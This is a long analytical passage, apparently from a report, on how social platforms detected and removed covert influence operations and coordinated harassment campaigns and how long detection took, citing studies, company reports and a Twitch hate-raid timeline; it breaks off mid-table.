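Some of that evidence was simple. John Kelly, a social media researcher who advised the Senate committee, found that someone had used one computer to register and run accounts posing as Americans on both the right and the left. The methods that linked spam accounts by IP address could in principle have connected these accounts. The Tennessee Republican Party also asked Twitter three times to remove @TEN_GOP, an agency account that posed as the party. The fake account had more than 150,000 followers, compared with 13,400 for the party's real account. Twitter closed it in August 2017.

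Government agencies gave the platforms little help. In October 2016 an FBI contractor analysed a different pro-Russian network of 13 Twitter accounts, but the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found no sign that anyone had told Twitter about it before the election. Facebook did exchange information with the FBI, but Facebook had to make the first contact.

A review of advertising purchases finally exposed the agency on Facebook. After Facebook published a paper on organised manipulation in April 2017, people outside the company asked whether the Russian effort had included advertisements. Stamos (2017), then Facebook's chief security officer, announced that the resulting review had found roughly 3,000 advertisements, costing about $100,000, from inauthentic accounts and pages. The Senate committee later found that the agency had paid for almost all of its advertisements in Russian roubles.

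Facebook also searched more broadly for political advertisements that might have come from Russia, including some bought by accounts with American IP addresses but with the language set to Russian. The Moscow Times (2017) reported that this search found another 2,200 advertisements, worth $50,000, which Facebook could not connect to any known organised effort. The language setting was weak evidence by itself, because many people in the United States speak Russian.

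By following the accounts that bought the advertisements, Facebook found a much larger body of ordinary posts. It estimated that 11.4 million Americans had seen at least one of the advertisements, and that as many as 126 million had come into contact with material from the agency's pages. Twitter's first counts were also too low. The company told a Senate hearing on 1 November 2017 that it had found 2,752 agency accounts, according to Good Morning America, and by September 2018 the total had passed 3,800. At the 2017 hearing, Senator Mark Warner complained that the companies' leaders had dismissed warnings from committee members since the start of the year.

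### Judging behaviour

In April 2018 Facebook expelled the Internet Research Agency under the headline "The IRA Has No Place on Facebook". By August the company was using a more general heading, "coordinated inauthentic behavior", according to Meta's index of announcements (2024). David Agranovich, Meta's director of threat disruption, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the company applies the term when people organise to sway public debate for a strategic purpose and rely mainly on fake accounts to do it.

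The definition needs the condition about fake accounts because a trade union or a campaign for a new bypass also coordinates to influence debate. Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* pointed out that plenty of posts in ordinary private groups would fit the rest of the definition. It added that the Internet Research Agency's own groups were full of posts by real people who believed in the cause. When a platform removes such a group, it also removes those people's posts.

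In *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (October 2019), Facebook said that when fake accounts were central to a domestic campaign with no government behind it, the company would remove every account, page and group directly involved, including authentic ones. Someone who helped run the campaign under their own name could therefore lose their account too.

A rule about behaviour spares the platform from deciding whose politics are acceptable. In 2026, Meta removed the 88 accounts of a network run from Ukraine and Bulgaria that called for support for Ukraine's military and warned of Russian influence in Europe. It did so under the same policy that it used against Russian networks with the opposite message.

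### How an investigation works

Automated systems and investigators do different jobs at Meta. Investigators handle the most sophisticated cases, and engineers then build what the investigators learn into automated detection. Agranovich testified that the company had disabled more than two billion fake accounts that year, and had disclosed a little over 200 covert influence operations since it began that work.

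An investigation begins with a lead, such as an odd account, a suspicious payment or a newspaper article. The investigator then looks for whatever else the same people control by following shared devices, connections, payment details, websites or suppliers. Meta noticed, for example, that two Russian campaigns had outsourced work to the same contractor. This method finds less when operators are careful. Meta's August 2026 report describes an Iranian network whose operators took steps to leave few technical links between accounts.

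Attribution comes next and has two parts. In a July 2018 explanation quoted by Colliver and colleagues, Stamos said that Facebook first tried to link the activity to the people who carried it out, and then to tie them to a sponsor such as a government or political organisation. Its investigators considered four kinds of evidence:

- political motive, meaning whose known aims the operation served
- signs that the accounts were coordinating and had not merely behaved alike by chance
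- tools and working habits that matched those of a known group
- technical traces, such as shared software or servers.

An IP address alone was not enough to identify the operators, because they might have taken over an innocent person's computer. Facebook often removed a network without publicly naming anyone. It could enforce its rule on deception without knowing who had paid for the network.

The company then removes the whole network at once, because operators who lose only one page can replace it. In 2016, for example, Facebook took down a single Internet Research Agency page, "Black Matters US". The agency replaced it with a page called "BM", which became one of its ten most active pages. The agency had learned from the removal that Facebook objected to the original page, and it still had its staff and the rest of its network.

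Publication is the last step. Before removing an operation, Facebook gave data to a few research partners, including Graphika and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, which wrote their own analyses. Meta also posts technical indicators online so that other companies can search for the same operators. Twitter was more open with researchers, and in October 2018 it published all the tweets from the agency's known accounts. Colliver and colleagues argued that Facebook's narrower sharing kept most researchers from learning how operators worked or tracing them across platforms, though they accepted that full disclosure could harm privacy or help imitators.

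### Where the leads came from

Colliver and colleagues also recorded how Facebook said it had found each of the 78 networks.

| Source of the lead | Networks |
|---|---|
| Facebook's ongoing investigations, or links to networks it had already removed | 25 |
| General monitoring by Facebook's own teams | 24 |
| Facebook's election monitoring | 10 |
| Press reports or other public research | 12 |
| Tips from researchers, security firms, journalists or civil society groups | 12 |
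| Tips from another social media company | 3 |
| Tips from law enforcement | 2 |
| Not specified | 3 |

The rows add up to more than 78 because Facebook sometimes credited more than one source for the same network. Outside sources account for 29 entries, or 37% of the 78 networks if none had two kinds of outside help. The briefing's summary gives a slightly lower figure, "almost a third". Facebook often didn't make clear whether a tip had started an investigation or only added to one.

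Even so, the share is high for outsiders with almost no access to the platform's data. It may understate their importance, because Facebook found 25 networks through earlier investigations and removals, some of which may have started with an outside tip. But an outside source counts here even if Facebook was already close to finding the network itself.

Facebook's internal searches had their own bias. Russia and Iran were the most common countries of origin, but Colliver and colleagues warned that this might partly reflect where Facebook and outside researchers were looking. The findings depended heavily on which languages the investigators spoke, where earlier networks had left clues and which countries worried politicians and the press. In a September 2020 memo, Sophie Zhang, a data scientist Facebook had recently fired, criticised the company for responding poorly to political manipulation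 around the world.

Outside leads still matter, although the later record is too incomplete to show a trend. Meta's August 2026 report has nine case studies besides those on Doppelganger, a long-running Russian campaign. Meta credits three to its own investigations and one to information from OpenAI, and gives no source for the other five. OpenAI's information concerned a Russian network that had invented a think tank, the "International Burke Institute", with AI-generated analysts and a supposed index of how independent countries were.

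### Detectors built outside the platforms

Academic researchers have tried to make the search more systematic. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) assumes that genuine users act more or less independently, so two accounts that are surprisingly alike in some respect may be working together. The method needs no examples of known offenders.

1. Choose a trace that coordinated accounts would probably share, such as a link, a picture, a posting time or a username.
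2. Draw a network that connects each account to the traces it has left. Traces that are popular with everyone can count for less, because it isn't suspicious for many accounts to mention the same celebrity.
3. Convert this into a network of accounts only, in which two accounts have a stronger link the more traces they share. Where sharing could be innocent, keep only the strongest links.
4. Pick out the groups of accounts that remain connected.

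SynchroTrap was similar but used only the timing and targets of actions. Pacheco and colleagues could choose a different trace for each kind of coordination they suspected, so they could find groups run by people as well as by programs.

Their first test used Twitter handles, the names that begin with an @ sign. An account could change its handle, and another account could then take the old one. The team examined logs from February 2017 to April 2019, covering about 1.5 million accounts that each appeared at least ten times. They treated an account as suspicious if it had used a handle that another account also used. They found 7,879 such accounts, about 0.5% of the total.

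Six accounts in one group shared seven handles, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt. The accounts posed as political fundraisers to try to take money from both sides. In another case, 23 accounts took the same handle within five days, possibly to preserve a persona that users had reported for abuse. Many of the other groups probably had nothing to do with politics. In some, a central account took over a handle and later gave it back, and Pacheco and colleagues presumed that the owner had paid a ransom.

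In a second test, Pacheco and colleagues looked for matching pictures in 31,772 tweets about the 2019 protests in Hong Kong. Twitter gave every upload a new address, so they compared the colours in the images instead. They dropped accounts that had tweeted fewer than five images and kept only the most similar 1% of account pairs. Of the three largest groups of accounts, two opposed the protests and one supported them. The method cannot distinguish a covert state operation from activists who coordinate openly, so they recommended that people inspect the groups before drawing conclusions.

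In *Content-based features predict social media influence operations* (2020), Alizadeh, Shapiro and colleagues trained classifiers on posts from ordinary American users and from accounts that Twitter and Reddit had already tied to Russian, Chinese or Venezuelan operations. Some tests matched the problem a platform faces. In these, a classifier trained on one month's known accounts had to identify the operation's posts from the following month, including posts from accounts not in the training data. The classifiers performed well across countries and platforms. The researchers suggested this was because producing propaganda on an industrial scale leaves a recognisable pattern in the content, even when no single post breaks a rule.

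This result shows that once investigators have identified some of an operation's accounts, the content of its posts can help them find the rest and notice when it returns. But a classifier of this kind must be trained on those first accounts, so it would help much less with an operator nobody has caught. The training data also came from accounts that the platforms had found, and operators who hid more successfully may write differently.

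### What removals achieve: Spamouflage and Doppelganger

Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese operation, survived years of removals. Platforms began taking down parts of it in 2019, the year Graphika described and named it. In August 2023 Meta removed 7,704 Facebook accounts and hundreds of pages, and linked the operation to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. By then Spamouflage was active on more than 50 platforms and other services. Meta also concluded that several clusters it had been dealing with separately belonged to the same operation.

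Meta found that the operation, though persistent, had struggled to reach real people. Most of the apparent engagement with its posts came from other fake accounts. This can't be credited entirely to the removals, because the content was often clumsy and might have failed anyway. Agranovich told the Canadian committee that over the previous two years, Chinese operations had begun to address more global audiences in languages other than Chinese.

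Doppelganger changed more visibly. Meta first reported on it in 2022 and attributed it to companies including the Social Design Agency, a Russian public relations firm. By late 2024 it had become a crude mass operation that bought large numbers of advertisements with a picture and a few words. These built no following. Because the operation now behaved like a spammer, it was vulnerable to the same defences, and Meta's automated systems usually blocked its advertisements before anyone saw them.

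In late January 2026 this activity stopped for more than a month. It resumed in March and began targeting Hungary ahead of the election there. Meanwhile, the Social Design Agency and ANO Dialog, an organisation founded by the Moscow city government, were running several smaller campaigns. One network of 51 accounts and pages promoted a party in Armenia's June 2026 election. Another targeted countries including Moldova and the United States. It used leading questions in opinion polls to get favourable results, which it then advertised.

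Meta argues that steady pressure forces operators to keep changing and so lowers the quality and reach of their work. The same report is more cautious elsewhere, saying that "Disruption displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them." It is plausible that pressure forces operators to change, although the elections in Hungary and Armenia could also explain some of the changes. Meta's own figures make the claim about reach harder to accept. The original operation built no audience on Meta's platforms, whereas the Armenian network's pages had about 9,600 followers and its Instagram accounts about 10,400. Some of these followers may have been fake, and Meta did remove the network, but the smaller campaigns still appear to have put more care into finding an audience.

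### Counting effort and measuring effect

Companies usually describe this work by counting removals. Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior Report* for December 2021 put the year's total at 52 networks. By August 2026 the company had removed 53 networks from Russia, 41 from Iran and 14 from China since it began reporting. Meta says it aims to report comprehensively on the networks it disrupts under this policy, so the totals are a reasonable record of its investigators' work.

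Platforms' takedown reports contain little information about how the operations affected their audiences. A rising number of takedowns could reflect more manipulation, more investigators or a broader definition of manipulation. The size of a network also doesn't indicate how much its operators invested in it. In the list compiled by Colliver and colleagues, the largest network had 1,995 accounts, pages and groups and spent $4 on advertisements, while another had 23 and spent about $1.16 million. Audience figures are imperfect too, since a person can scroll past a post without reading it, and roughly a quarter of the Internet Research Agency's advertisements reached nobody.

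In *The Breakout Scale* (2020), Ben Nimmo, then an investigator at Graphika, proposed asking instead how far an operation's message had travelled beyond where the operators put it. "Breakout" means that the message has moved from the community where it started into a new one.

| Category | How far the operation has spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | It stays within one community on one platform |
| 2 | It breaks out on one platform, or appears on several without breaking out |
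| 3 | It breaks out on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream media outside social networks repeat it |
| 5 | Celebrities or other prominent people amplify it |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or it calls for violence |

An investigator can apply the scale while an operation is still running, without waiting for an opinion survey. The invented Burke Institute appeared on several platforms, but its Facebook pages and Instagram accounts had only about 200 followers each. Unless it found a real audience elsewhere, it belongs in category 2. The Internet Research Agency repeatedly reached the upper categories. It reached category 4 when more than 40 American journalists cited "Jenn Abrams", a person it had invented, and category 5 when politicians and celebrities retweeted its account @TEN_GOP.

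In May 2016 the agency used two Facebook pages to call opposing protests at the same time outside an Islamic centre in Houston. People turned up for both and shouted at each other, which puts the operation in category 6. The agency had spent $200 promoting the events, so the operation would have looked trivial if judged by its advertising budget or the number of pages involved.

The scale measures how far a message spreads, not whether it changed anyone's mind or vote. Much of the evidence for the higher categories is also outside the platform, in newspapers and on the street, where the platform's investigators have no better access than anyone else. Announcing a takedown can also help the operation by inviting uncritical media coverage, which Agranovich listed among the ways influence operations now gain attention. An operation that reached nobody while it was running could still get its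 claims into the news after its removal.

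## How did platforms detect coordinated harassment?

Unlike an influence operation, a harassment campaign needs only a target, not an audience. In brigading, many accounts act together to harass or silence a person or community. Suppose 400 people each leave one rude comment under someone's video in an evening. The person who made the video faces all 400, but a reviewer who checks any single comment may find nothing that breaks a rule.

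Methods for finding fake accounts often don't detect coordinated harassment, because the attackers may be real people using their own accounts. *You Know What to Do* (Mariconti, Suarez-Tangil and colleagues, 2018) points out that spam defences look for automated activity, whereas people carry out these attacks by hand. The attackers also tend to plan on a different website, so the platform can see them arrive but not who organised them. Platforms therefore mostly waited for users to complain. Researchers tried to improve detection by looking at when the comments arrived, what the target had posted and where the attackers came from.

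### Comments that keep time with a thread

Users of /pol/, the "Politically Incorrect" section of the anonymous message board 4chan, often attacked YouTube videos. Typically, someone posted a link to a video, and hateful comments soon appeared under the video. Explicit calls for such a "raid" broke 4chan's rules, so searching for them would have missed many attacks. *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump* (Hine, Onaolapo et al., 2016) instead looked for YouTube comments whose timing matched the discussion on 4chan.

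The researchers collected 10,809 threads from the summer of 2016, which linked to 19,568 videos. For each thread and linked video, they calculated the time gap between every post and every comment. If one gap keeps recurring, the posts and comments are probably synchronized. Suppose people post in the thread at 10:00, 10:07 and 10:20, and comments appear under the video at 10:02, 10:09 and 10:22. Three of the nine gaps are exactly two minutes, and no other gap occurs twice, so the estimated lag is two minutes. Some threads lasted much longer than others, so the researchers expressed each lag as a fraction of the thread's lifetime.

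Commenting peaked during the life of the thread on 14% of the videos. A video's popularity could cause that peak without a raid. But the closer the lag was to zero, the more comments contained words from a hate speech dictionary. The closely synchronised videos also tended to share commenters with other videos, which suggests that some people took part in several raids. Hine and colleagues did not claim that they could tell whether a particular video had been raided, and a dictionary can't recognise sarcasm or context. YouTube would also have had to monitor 4chan to use the method.

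Activity on the site where users plan a campaign can be a poor guide to the harm elsewhere. In September 2016, /pol/ users launched a campaign to spread coded slurs across social media. They used one of the code words on /pol/ more than five times as often as normal. But on Twitter, the campaign's most popular hashtag appeared in only five of about 3 million sampled tweets on its busiest day.

### Predicting the target

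Timing can reveal a raid only after it has begun, so Mariconti and colleagues tried to predict, when someone uploaded a video, whether raiders would attack it. They used 428 videos from the 4chan data that showed clear signs of a raid, 789 that /pol/ users had linked to but apparently left alone, and 14,444 other YouTube videos from a similar mix of categories. One classifier used the title, tags and other details, another used a transcript of the speech, and a third used the preview image. The researchers then combined the three scores.

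The combined classifier would score a raided video higher than another video about 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It would be less useful in practice than this suggests because raids are rare. Only 85 of the almost 15,000 videos in the test were raided. The classifier found 88% of them, but only 3% of the videos it flagged were raided, so YouTube would have had to watch about 2,400 videos to protect 75. Raided videos are even rarer on the real service, so a larger share of the flagged videos would be false positives.

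Precision rose to about 35% when the test included only videos that /pol/ had linked to. But raiders had attacked 16% of the videos in that test, so knowing about the link accounted for much of the improvement.

False positives matter less if the response is mild. Mariconti and colleagues suggested warning the uploader, slowing down comments or holding them for approval. But the words that stood out in the transcripts of raided videos included "black", "police" and "gun", so even mild restrictions would probably fall most often on people discussing race and policing.

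### Communities that start conflicts

*TUBERAIDER* (2023) examined how to trace attacks on YouTube videos to the communities behind them. This is easier on Reddit, which hosts both the attackers' community and the target's. *Community Interaction and Conflict on the Web* (Kumar, Hamilton and colleagues, 2018) studied activity in 36,000 Reddit communities from January 2014 to April 2017.

1. They found 137,113 cases in which a post in one community linked to a post in another.
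2. They counted how many comments members of the linking community left on the linked post in the 12 hours before and after the link appeared.
3. They made the same count for a similar post without a link, since some people would have visited anyway. Comments on these posts grew by a factor of 1.6 on average, compared with 8.8 on the linked posts.
4. They treated growth above 1.6 as evidence that the link had sent people over, which gave 22,075 cases.
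5. A classifier judged the tone of the linking post and labelled 1,809 of these cases as hostile.

Fewer than 1% of the communities started 74% of the hostile cases. Very active members usually posted the link that led to an attack, while less active members carried it out. Afterwards, the defenders took part less in their own community, and the attackers became more active in it.

Moderators could therefore catch most conflicts by watching a small number of communities. However, the tone classifier was right only about 80% of the time, so some of the 1,809 cases were probably not hostile. *Extracting Inter-community Conflicts in Reddit* (Datta and Adar, 2018) found that large communities get into more conflicts because they have more users, and that most of these conflicts are minor. In its data, 77.2% of conflicts went both ways, so the community that posts a hostile link isn't always the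 only aggressor.

Kumar and colleagues also built a program to predict, as soon as a link was posted, whether it would send users to the linked community. Given one link that did and one that didn't, the program ranked the first higher 76% of the time, compared with 67% for a simpler model. Moderators could use these predictions to prepare before the users arrived.

### The Twitch hate raids of 2021

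On Twitch, people broadcast live video while viewers write in a chat beside it. In a hate raid, a group of accounts, often automated, floods that chat with abuse. The raids became a crisis for the company in the summer of 2021.

- **February 2021:** Strangers shout racist abuse at the streamer Daniel Larsh during a game. Larsh believes the reaction made him a lasting target, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Twitch hate raids increase after online streamer reacts*. His harassers gather on Discord, a separate chat service.
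- **13 April:** A user describes a hate raid on Twitch's main Reddit forum. This is the earliest explicit description that Cai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Hate Raids on Twitch*, found there.
- **About June:** One of Larsh's volunteer moderators starts building tools to delete abusive messages and images automatically.
- **July:** Raiders attack RekItRaven, a Black streamer. Later attacks include Raven's address and information about their children, according to NPR's *Twitch Users Are Boycotting Over Attacks Targeting Black, Queer And Disabled People* (2021).
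- **9 August:** Raven starts the hashtag #TwitchDoBetter, according to TechRadar's *When action leads to inaction*.
- **11 August:** Twitch announces that it has closed a gap in its chat filters. It promises better account verification "later this year", according to PC Gamer's *After a flood of 'hate-raiding', Twitch responds to calls to do more*.
- **14 August:** A developer called Sery asks users for examples of raid messages and builds a moderation bot within weeks. Two months later streamers have added it to their channels more than 55,000 times, as Han, Seering and colleagues (2023) report in another paper called *Hate Raids on Twitch*.
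- **1 September:** Streamers and viewers boycott Twitch for a day. One outside estimate puts the drop in activity at up to 15%.
- **9 September:** Twitch sues two pseudonymous users over the raids, according to WSGR's *Twitch Files a Lawsuit to Enforce Account Termination* (2021). The complaint says that they had come back with new accounts after Twitch banned them, according to Dexerto's *Twitch is suing two users allegedly behind streamer hate raids*.
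- **29 September:** Twitch lets streamers require a verified phone number from people who want to chat.
- **Late November 2022:** Twitch releases Shield Mode, which works much like the "panic buttons" that users had built in 2021 to lock down a chat at once.

Han and colleagues recorded about 245 million chat messages on 9,664 popular Twitch channels from 2 to 16 September 2021. They started with a list of 1.3 million suspected bots that Twitch users had compiled, and found messages from 516 of them. They then searched for nearly identical messages from other accounts until they found no more. This search identified 1,583 accounts and 60 raids. Half of the raided channels faced at least 32 accounts, and in most raids all the messages arrived in under 16 seconds.

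Twitch soon disabled most of these accounts, but this did little good because the abuse had already appeared. The attackers also lost little of value, since almost 65% of the accounts had raided only one channel in the sample.

Streamers told Han and colleagues about much longer raids, lasting three hours or more, but none of these appeared in the recorded data. The sample left out channels that averaged fewer than 100 viewers, although many targets were small channels. It also depended on the users' list of bots, so it may have missed raids that nobody had documented.

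No moderator can read and remove dozens of messages in 16 seconds, so protection has to be in place before the raid. Twitch introduced phone verification seven weeks after its first public response and more than five months after the Reddit description from April. In *Securing your Chat with Phone and Email Verification* (2021), Twitch said it had spent "many months" on the tool, which had to work across devices and regions from the first day, so work must have started before the August hashtag.

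Users could release and revise their own tools much faster than Twitch could, but these tools protected only the channels that installed them. Twitch could make suspended accounts harder to replace across the whole service. It allowed five accounts per phone number and suspended all five if it suspended one. Han and colleagues argued that established measures, such as limiting how quickly people can create accounts, might have prevented many of the attacks. Such measures also deter legitimate newcomers, whom small streamers need in order to grow. Twitch left phone verification off by default, so each streamer had to decide whether to require it.

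In March 2022, streamers from a rival site, Cozy.tv, organised raids on women and LGBTQ+ streamers. Han and colleagues thought that defences against bots would probably not have stopped these raids, because people carried them out by hand.

### Rules on brigading and mass reporting

Meta's 2021 rules covered brigading as well as mass reporting, in which attackers file coordinated false complaints to get a target's account or posts removed. Meta defines brigading as coordinated harassment meant to intimidate and silence people, often through repeated private messages or large numbers of comments. Unlike the definition of coordinated inauthentic behaviour, this definition doesn't mention fake accounts, so it can cover real people acting under their own names. Meta still has to distinguish coordinated harassers from a crowd of customers angry about the same thing, and the evidence of planning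 may be on another service.

Mass reporting corrupts the user reports that platforms rely on. If a platform removes a post after a certain number of complaints, any large enough group can get it removed.

One remedy is to weight each report by the reporter's record. Suppose a report's weight is the share of that person's earlier reports that reviewers upheld. Then 25 reports from accounts with a 90% success rate would count for 22.5, more than the 20 for a thousand reports from accounts with a 2% success rate. But people who have never reported anything have no record, and if their reports count for very little, the platform may ignore a genuine victim's first complaint.

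A platform can also limit how many reports an account may file in a day, which forces attackers to use more accounts. But a streamer may have good reason to report hundreds of messages during a three-hour raid. A limit on how many different people an account can report would affect attackers less, since they usually concentrate on one target. Platforms may do better to look for groups of accounts that repeatedly report the same targets at the same time, much as SynchroTrap did with likes. Human review before a removal adds protection but leaves real abuse online longer.

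### "Cyber special operations"

In February 2026, OpenAI described a campaign that included brigading and mass reporting. OpenAI had banned a ChatGPT account linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user mostly asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on "cyber special operations" against critics of the Chinese government. In mid-October 2025, the user also asked for help planning a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who later became prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but at the end of the month the user returned with a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

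YouTube and Twitch could see attacks but little of the planning. OpenAI could see the planning through the user's documents, which described more than 100 tactics, 300 operators in one province and thousands of accounts across more than 300 foreign platforms, but it saw almost nothing of the harassment itself. The posts it later found did not appear to come from its models, and the targets could not have reported ChatGPT's involvement because they had no way of knowing about it.

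The officials may also have exaggerated their own work in the documents, so OpenAI searched public sources for activity that matched what the documents described.

| What the user's documents described | What OpenAI found in public | What it could not confirm |
|---|---|---|
| A campaign against Takaichi | A matching hashtag and memes on several sites from late October 2025 | That platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days |
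| Thousands of reports to X against the dissident Hui Bo | X had restricted Hui's account | Whether anyone sent the reports, and whether they caused the restriction |
| Fake Bluesky accounts posing as dissidents | Five accounts imitating Hui, all created on the same day | Who created them |
| False news that the dissident Jie Lijian had died | A 2023 Voice of America report on fake obituaries and gravestones, and a matching X account | Who ran the X account |
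| Operators posing as US immigration officials to warn a dissident | Nothing, because it happened offline | Whether it happened |

X could check the claim about Hui against its own records of who filed complaints and when, and why it restricted the account. The records might not give a simple answer, because according to the documents, operators had provoked Hui into arguing and then reported the replies. A reviewer who saw only those replies might have upheld some of the complaints.

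Most of the posts that OpenAI found had attracted almost no attention. The documents recorded more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them had received over 300 shares or comments. That would rank low on Nimmo's Breakout Scale, but a threat can do harm even if only the target reads it. According to the documents, some dissidents had posted less or given up entirely. OpenAI could not verify this, though it found that Hui's account and two others named as targets were still active on 30 November 2025.

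## How long did detection take, and what did the delay cost?

The detection lag has two parts. First, the abusive activity runs without leaving any signal that the defender could notice. Then a signal appears, such as a user report or a newspaper article, but nobody yet recognises what it means. The response lag is the time between that recognition and the defender's response. After the response, the activity's operator needs some time to return.

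The periods need different remedies. A company that gets no signals has to collect more evidence, while one that overlooks the signals it gets needs people or programs to connect them. Neither remedy helps much if engineers then need months to build a defence.

| Case | What the record shows | Where the defender lost most |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing attack on Facebook, described in 2011 | Facebook detected it in hour 8 and responded immediately | Between the start and recognition |
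| Spam accounts that Twitter caught, 2010–11 | 77% lasted no more than a day after their first tweet, but one campaign ran for all seven months of the study | The operators' return, because they could replace lost accounts quickly |
| Webmail accounts that sent spam, described in 2015 | The provider usually took a day if an account used one IP address, and up to a week if it used many | Between the start and recognition |
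| A typical hate raid on Twitch, September 2021 | All the messages arrived in under 16 seconds | Between recognition and response, because the raid ended before anyone could act |
| Hate raids across Twitch, 2021 | A user described one on 13 April, and Twitch introduced phone verification on 29 September | Between the first signal and the response |
| Internet Research Agency on Facebook | The press exposed the agency in 2014, it began posting on Facebook in January 2015, and Facebook announced its discovery in September 2017 | Between the first signal and recognition |
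| Spamouflage | Platforms began removing it in 2019, and it was active on more than 50 services in August 2023 | The operators' return |

The delays ranged from seconds to years, and a lack of signals doesn't explain the longest ones. Journalists had described the Internet Research Agency before it posted anything on Facebook. Twitch users were discussing hate raids almost four months before the company first responded publicly. The record doesn't show when Twitch recognised the problem, so we can't tell how much of the delay was slow recognition and how much was slow engineering.

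Researchers have rarely measured how long operators take to return after a takedown. Thomas and colleagues did so in their 2013 study of account merchants, which followed 27 sellers who, in active months, had registered 10% to 20% of all the accounts that Twitter later flagged for spam. With the researchers' help, Twitter suspended an estimated 95% of the accounts these merchants had registered, including unsold stock. The team immediately ordered about 14,000 more accounts and found that Twitter had already suspended 90% of them. Two weeks later, the figure for a new batch was 54%, so nearly half of the accounts the merchants delivered worked again.

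### Why published lags mislead

Twitter's 77% covers only the spam accounts it caught, which Thomas, Grier and colleagues put at 37% of those in their data. Twitter therefore stopped about 28% of all the spam accounts within a day (0.77 × 0.37). The rest lasted longer or escaped suspension throughout the study. The 28% is rough, because the estimate of missed spammers comes from finding 12 in a sample of 200 active accounts. Allowing for sampling error, the true share stopped within a day could be anywhere from about 21% to 43%.

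The 77% figure also relies on approximate dates. The researchers could not see when an account was suspended, so they measured its lifetime from the first tweet they had collected to the last. If an operator registered an account, left it idle for a month and then used it for an afternoon, its recorded lifetime was less than a day.

Cola, Mazza and Tesconi (2023), in *Twitter Newcomers*, measured the delay from registration. They found 510,841 new accounts in the second half of April 2020, on average 16 seconds after each was created, and monitored them for 21 days. Twitter suspended 24.5% of them in that time. Only 4% of these suspensions came on an account's first day, and 81.7% came on its sixteenth. By the official dates, Twitter had become much slower to suspend accounts since 2011.

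But about 90% of the suspended accounts had stopped all activity within 24 hours of registration. Cola and colleagues think Twitter probably froze most of them early and suspended them in bulk later. If so, the official date overstates the real lag by about two weeks. Some may instead have been stockpiled for later use, since more than three-quarters of the suspended accounts never did anything the researchers could see. When the team checked again after two years, Twitter had suspended another 16,673 accounts from the original group. These made up about 12% of all suspensions, and a study that ended after three weeks would have missed them.

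*How does Twitter account moderation work?* (Pierri, Luceri and colleagues, 2023) also measures an account's lifetime up to its last appearance in the data. The study covers accounts that tweeted about Russia's invasion of Ukraine or the French presidential election in 2022. Among new accounts that Twitter suspended, the median lifetime was one day, much as in 2011. However, "new" here means created while the researchers were collecting tweets, about two months for Ukraine and six weeks for France, so no new account could have a longer recorded lifetime than that. In the Ukraine data, 58% of the suspended accounts were older. The paper also cites earlier research on more than two million suspended accounts, over 60% of which had been active for more than two years. The one-day median applies only to new accounts, and abusive accounts in general may have survived much longer.

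Investigators also set start dates in hindsight, so the measured lag can grow if they find earlier activity. Facebook could date the beginning of the phishing attack only after detecting it and tracing the earlier messages. The lag for the Internet Research Agency is two years and eight months measured from its first Facebook post, but around four years measured from its first English tweets to Americans.

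Companies can also choose which interval to publish. Their transparency reports typically give the time from a complaint to the company's action (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025, *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*). If a post stays up for 30 days before anyone complains and the company removes it six hours later, the report will record a delay of six hours.

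Truong and colleagues instead used a public database in which the European Union requires platforms to explain their moderation decisions. The entries include the dates when content was posted and removed. In 2024, illegal content on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat took from several days to weeks to remove, and in some cases as long as a year.

This measure still depends on data the companies enter. Platforms attribute more than 99% of their decisions to breaches of their own terms, so few can be studied as illegal content. YouTube supplied about 80% of the roughly 512,000 decisions in the audit. The researchers excluded X because its entries showed suspicious patterns, and they discarded 2,949 TikTok records with a posting date of 1 January 2000, before TikTok existed.

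### What a day cost on Twitter

The length of a delay doesn't show how much harm it caused. The 575,000 idle accounts that Meta disabled had done little or no harm, while a hate raid did its harm in seconds. Delay is especially harmful when the attacker uses each victim to reach the next.

In *Consequences of Connectivity*, Thomas, Li and colleagues (2014) studied hijacked Twitter accounts. They collected 8.7 billion tweets from January to October 2013 and grouped those with similar text, the same links or overlapping users. If Twitter had since suspended most of the accounts in a group, the group was probably spam from fake accounts. If many of the tweets had disappeared but the accounts remained, the owners had probably lost control temporarily and later deleted the tweets. A classifier based mainly on these differences identified 2,661 hijacking outbreaks with almost 14 million victims.

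On the first day of an outbreak, 30% of the victims appeared, and the median outbreak lasted nine days. Stopping every outbreak within 24 hours would have spared the other 70%. Spam campaigns run from fake accounts moved faster. Within a day, 65% of the accounts had posted, so the same deadline would have kept at most 35% from taking part.

When users or Twitter deleted a hijacker's tweet, they took a median of less than an hour. Thomas and colleagues suggested that Twitter could look for many deletions of similar tweets and use them as an early warning to protect other users. In this case, most of the delay came between the first deletions and recognition of the wider attack, because each owner noticed only their own account.

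The 70% is a best case, though. The researchers labelled the outbreaks a month after collecting the last tweets, so they knew about all the later deletions and suspensions. A live system would have had only the first day's evidence. They also dropped groups with fewer than 2,000 users, so the result applies to large outbreaks.

Many of the victims did not recover fully. After the last spam tweet, 21% never tweeted again, compared with 3% of a random sample of users, and 57% lost followers, compared with 18% of the random sample. Hijacking may not have caused all of this, since people who were losing interest in Twitter may also have been careless with their accounts. The risk of being hijacked also grew as an outbreak spread, from 0.1% for a user with one hijacked account among their connections to 1% for a user with 20.

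### The half-life of harm

Schneider and Rizoiu (2023), in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, modelled how one harmful post sets off others. They described a post by its potential harm, which is the number of further harmful posts it generates, and its half-life, which is the time in which half of those appear. If the flow of new posts declines steadily, so that half of what remains appears in each half-life, the share of the harm that a removal can still prevent is:

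share still preventable = 2^(−delay ÷ half-life)

After a 24-hour delay, the share of harm that is still preventable is 2^(−1), or half, if the half-life is 24 hours. If the half-life is two hours, twelve half-lives have passed and the share is 2^(−12), or about 0.02%.

| Half-life | Preventable after 1 hour | After 24 hours | After 7 days |
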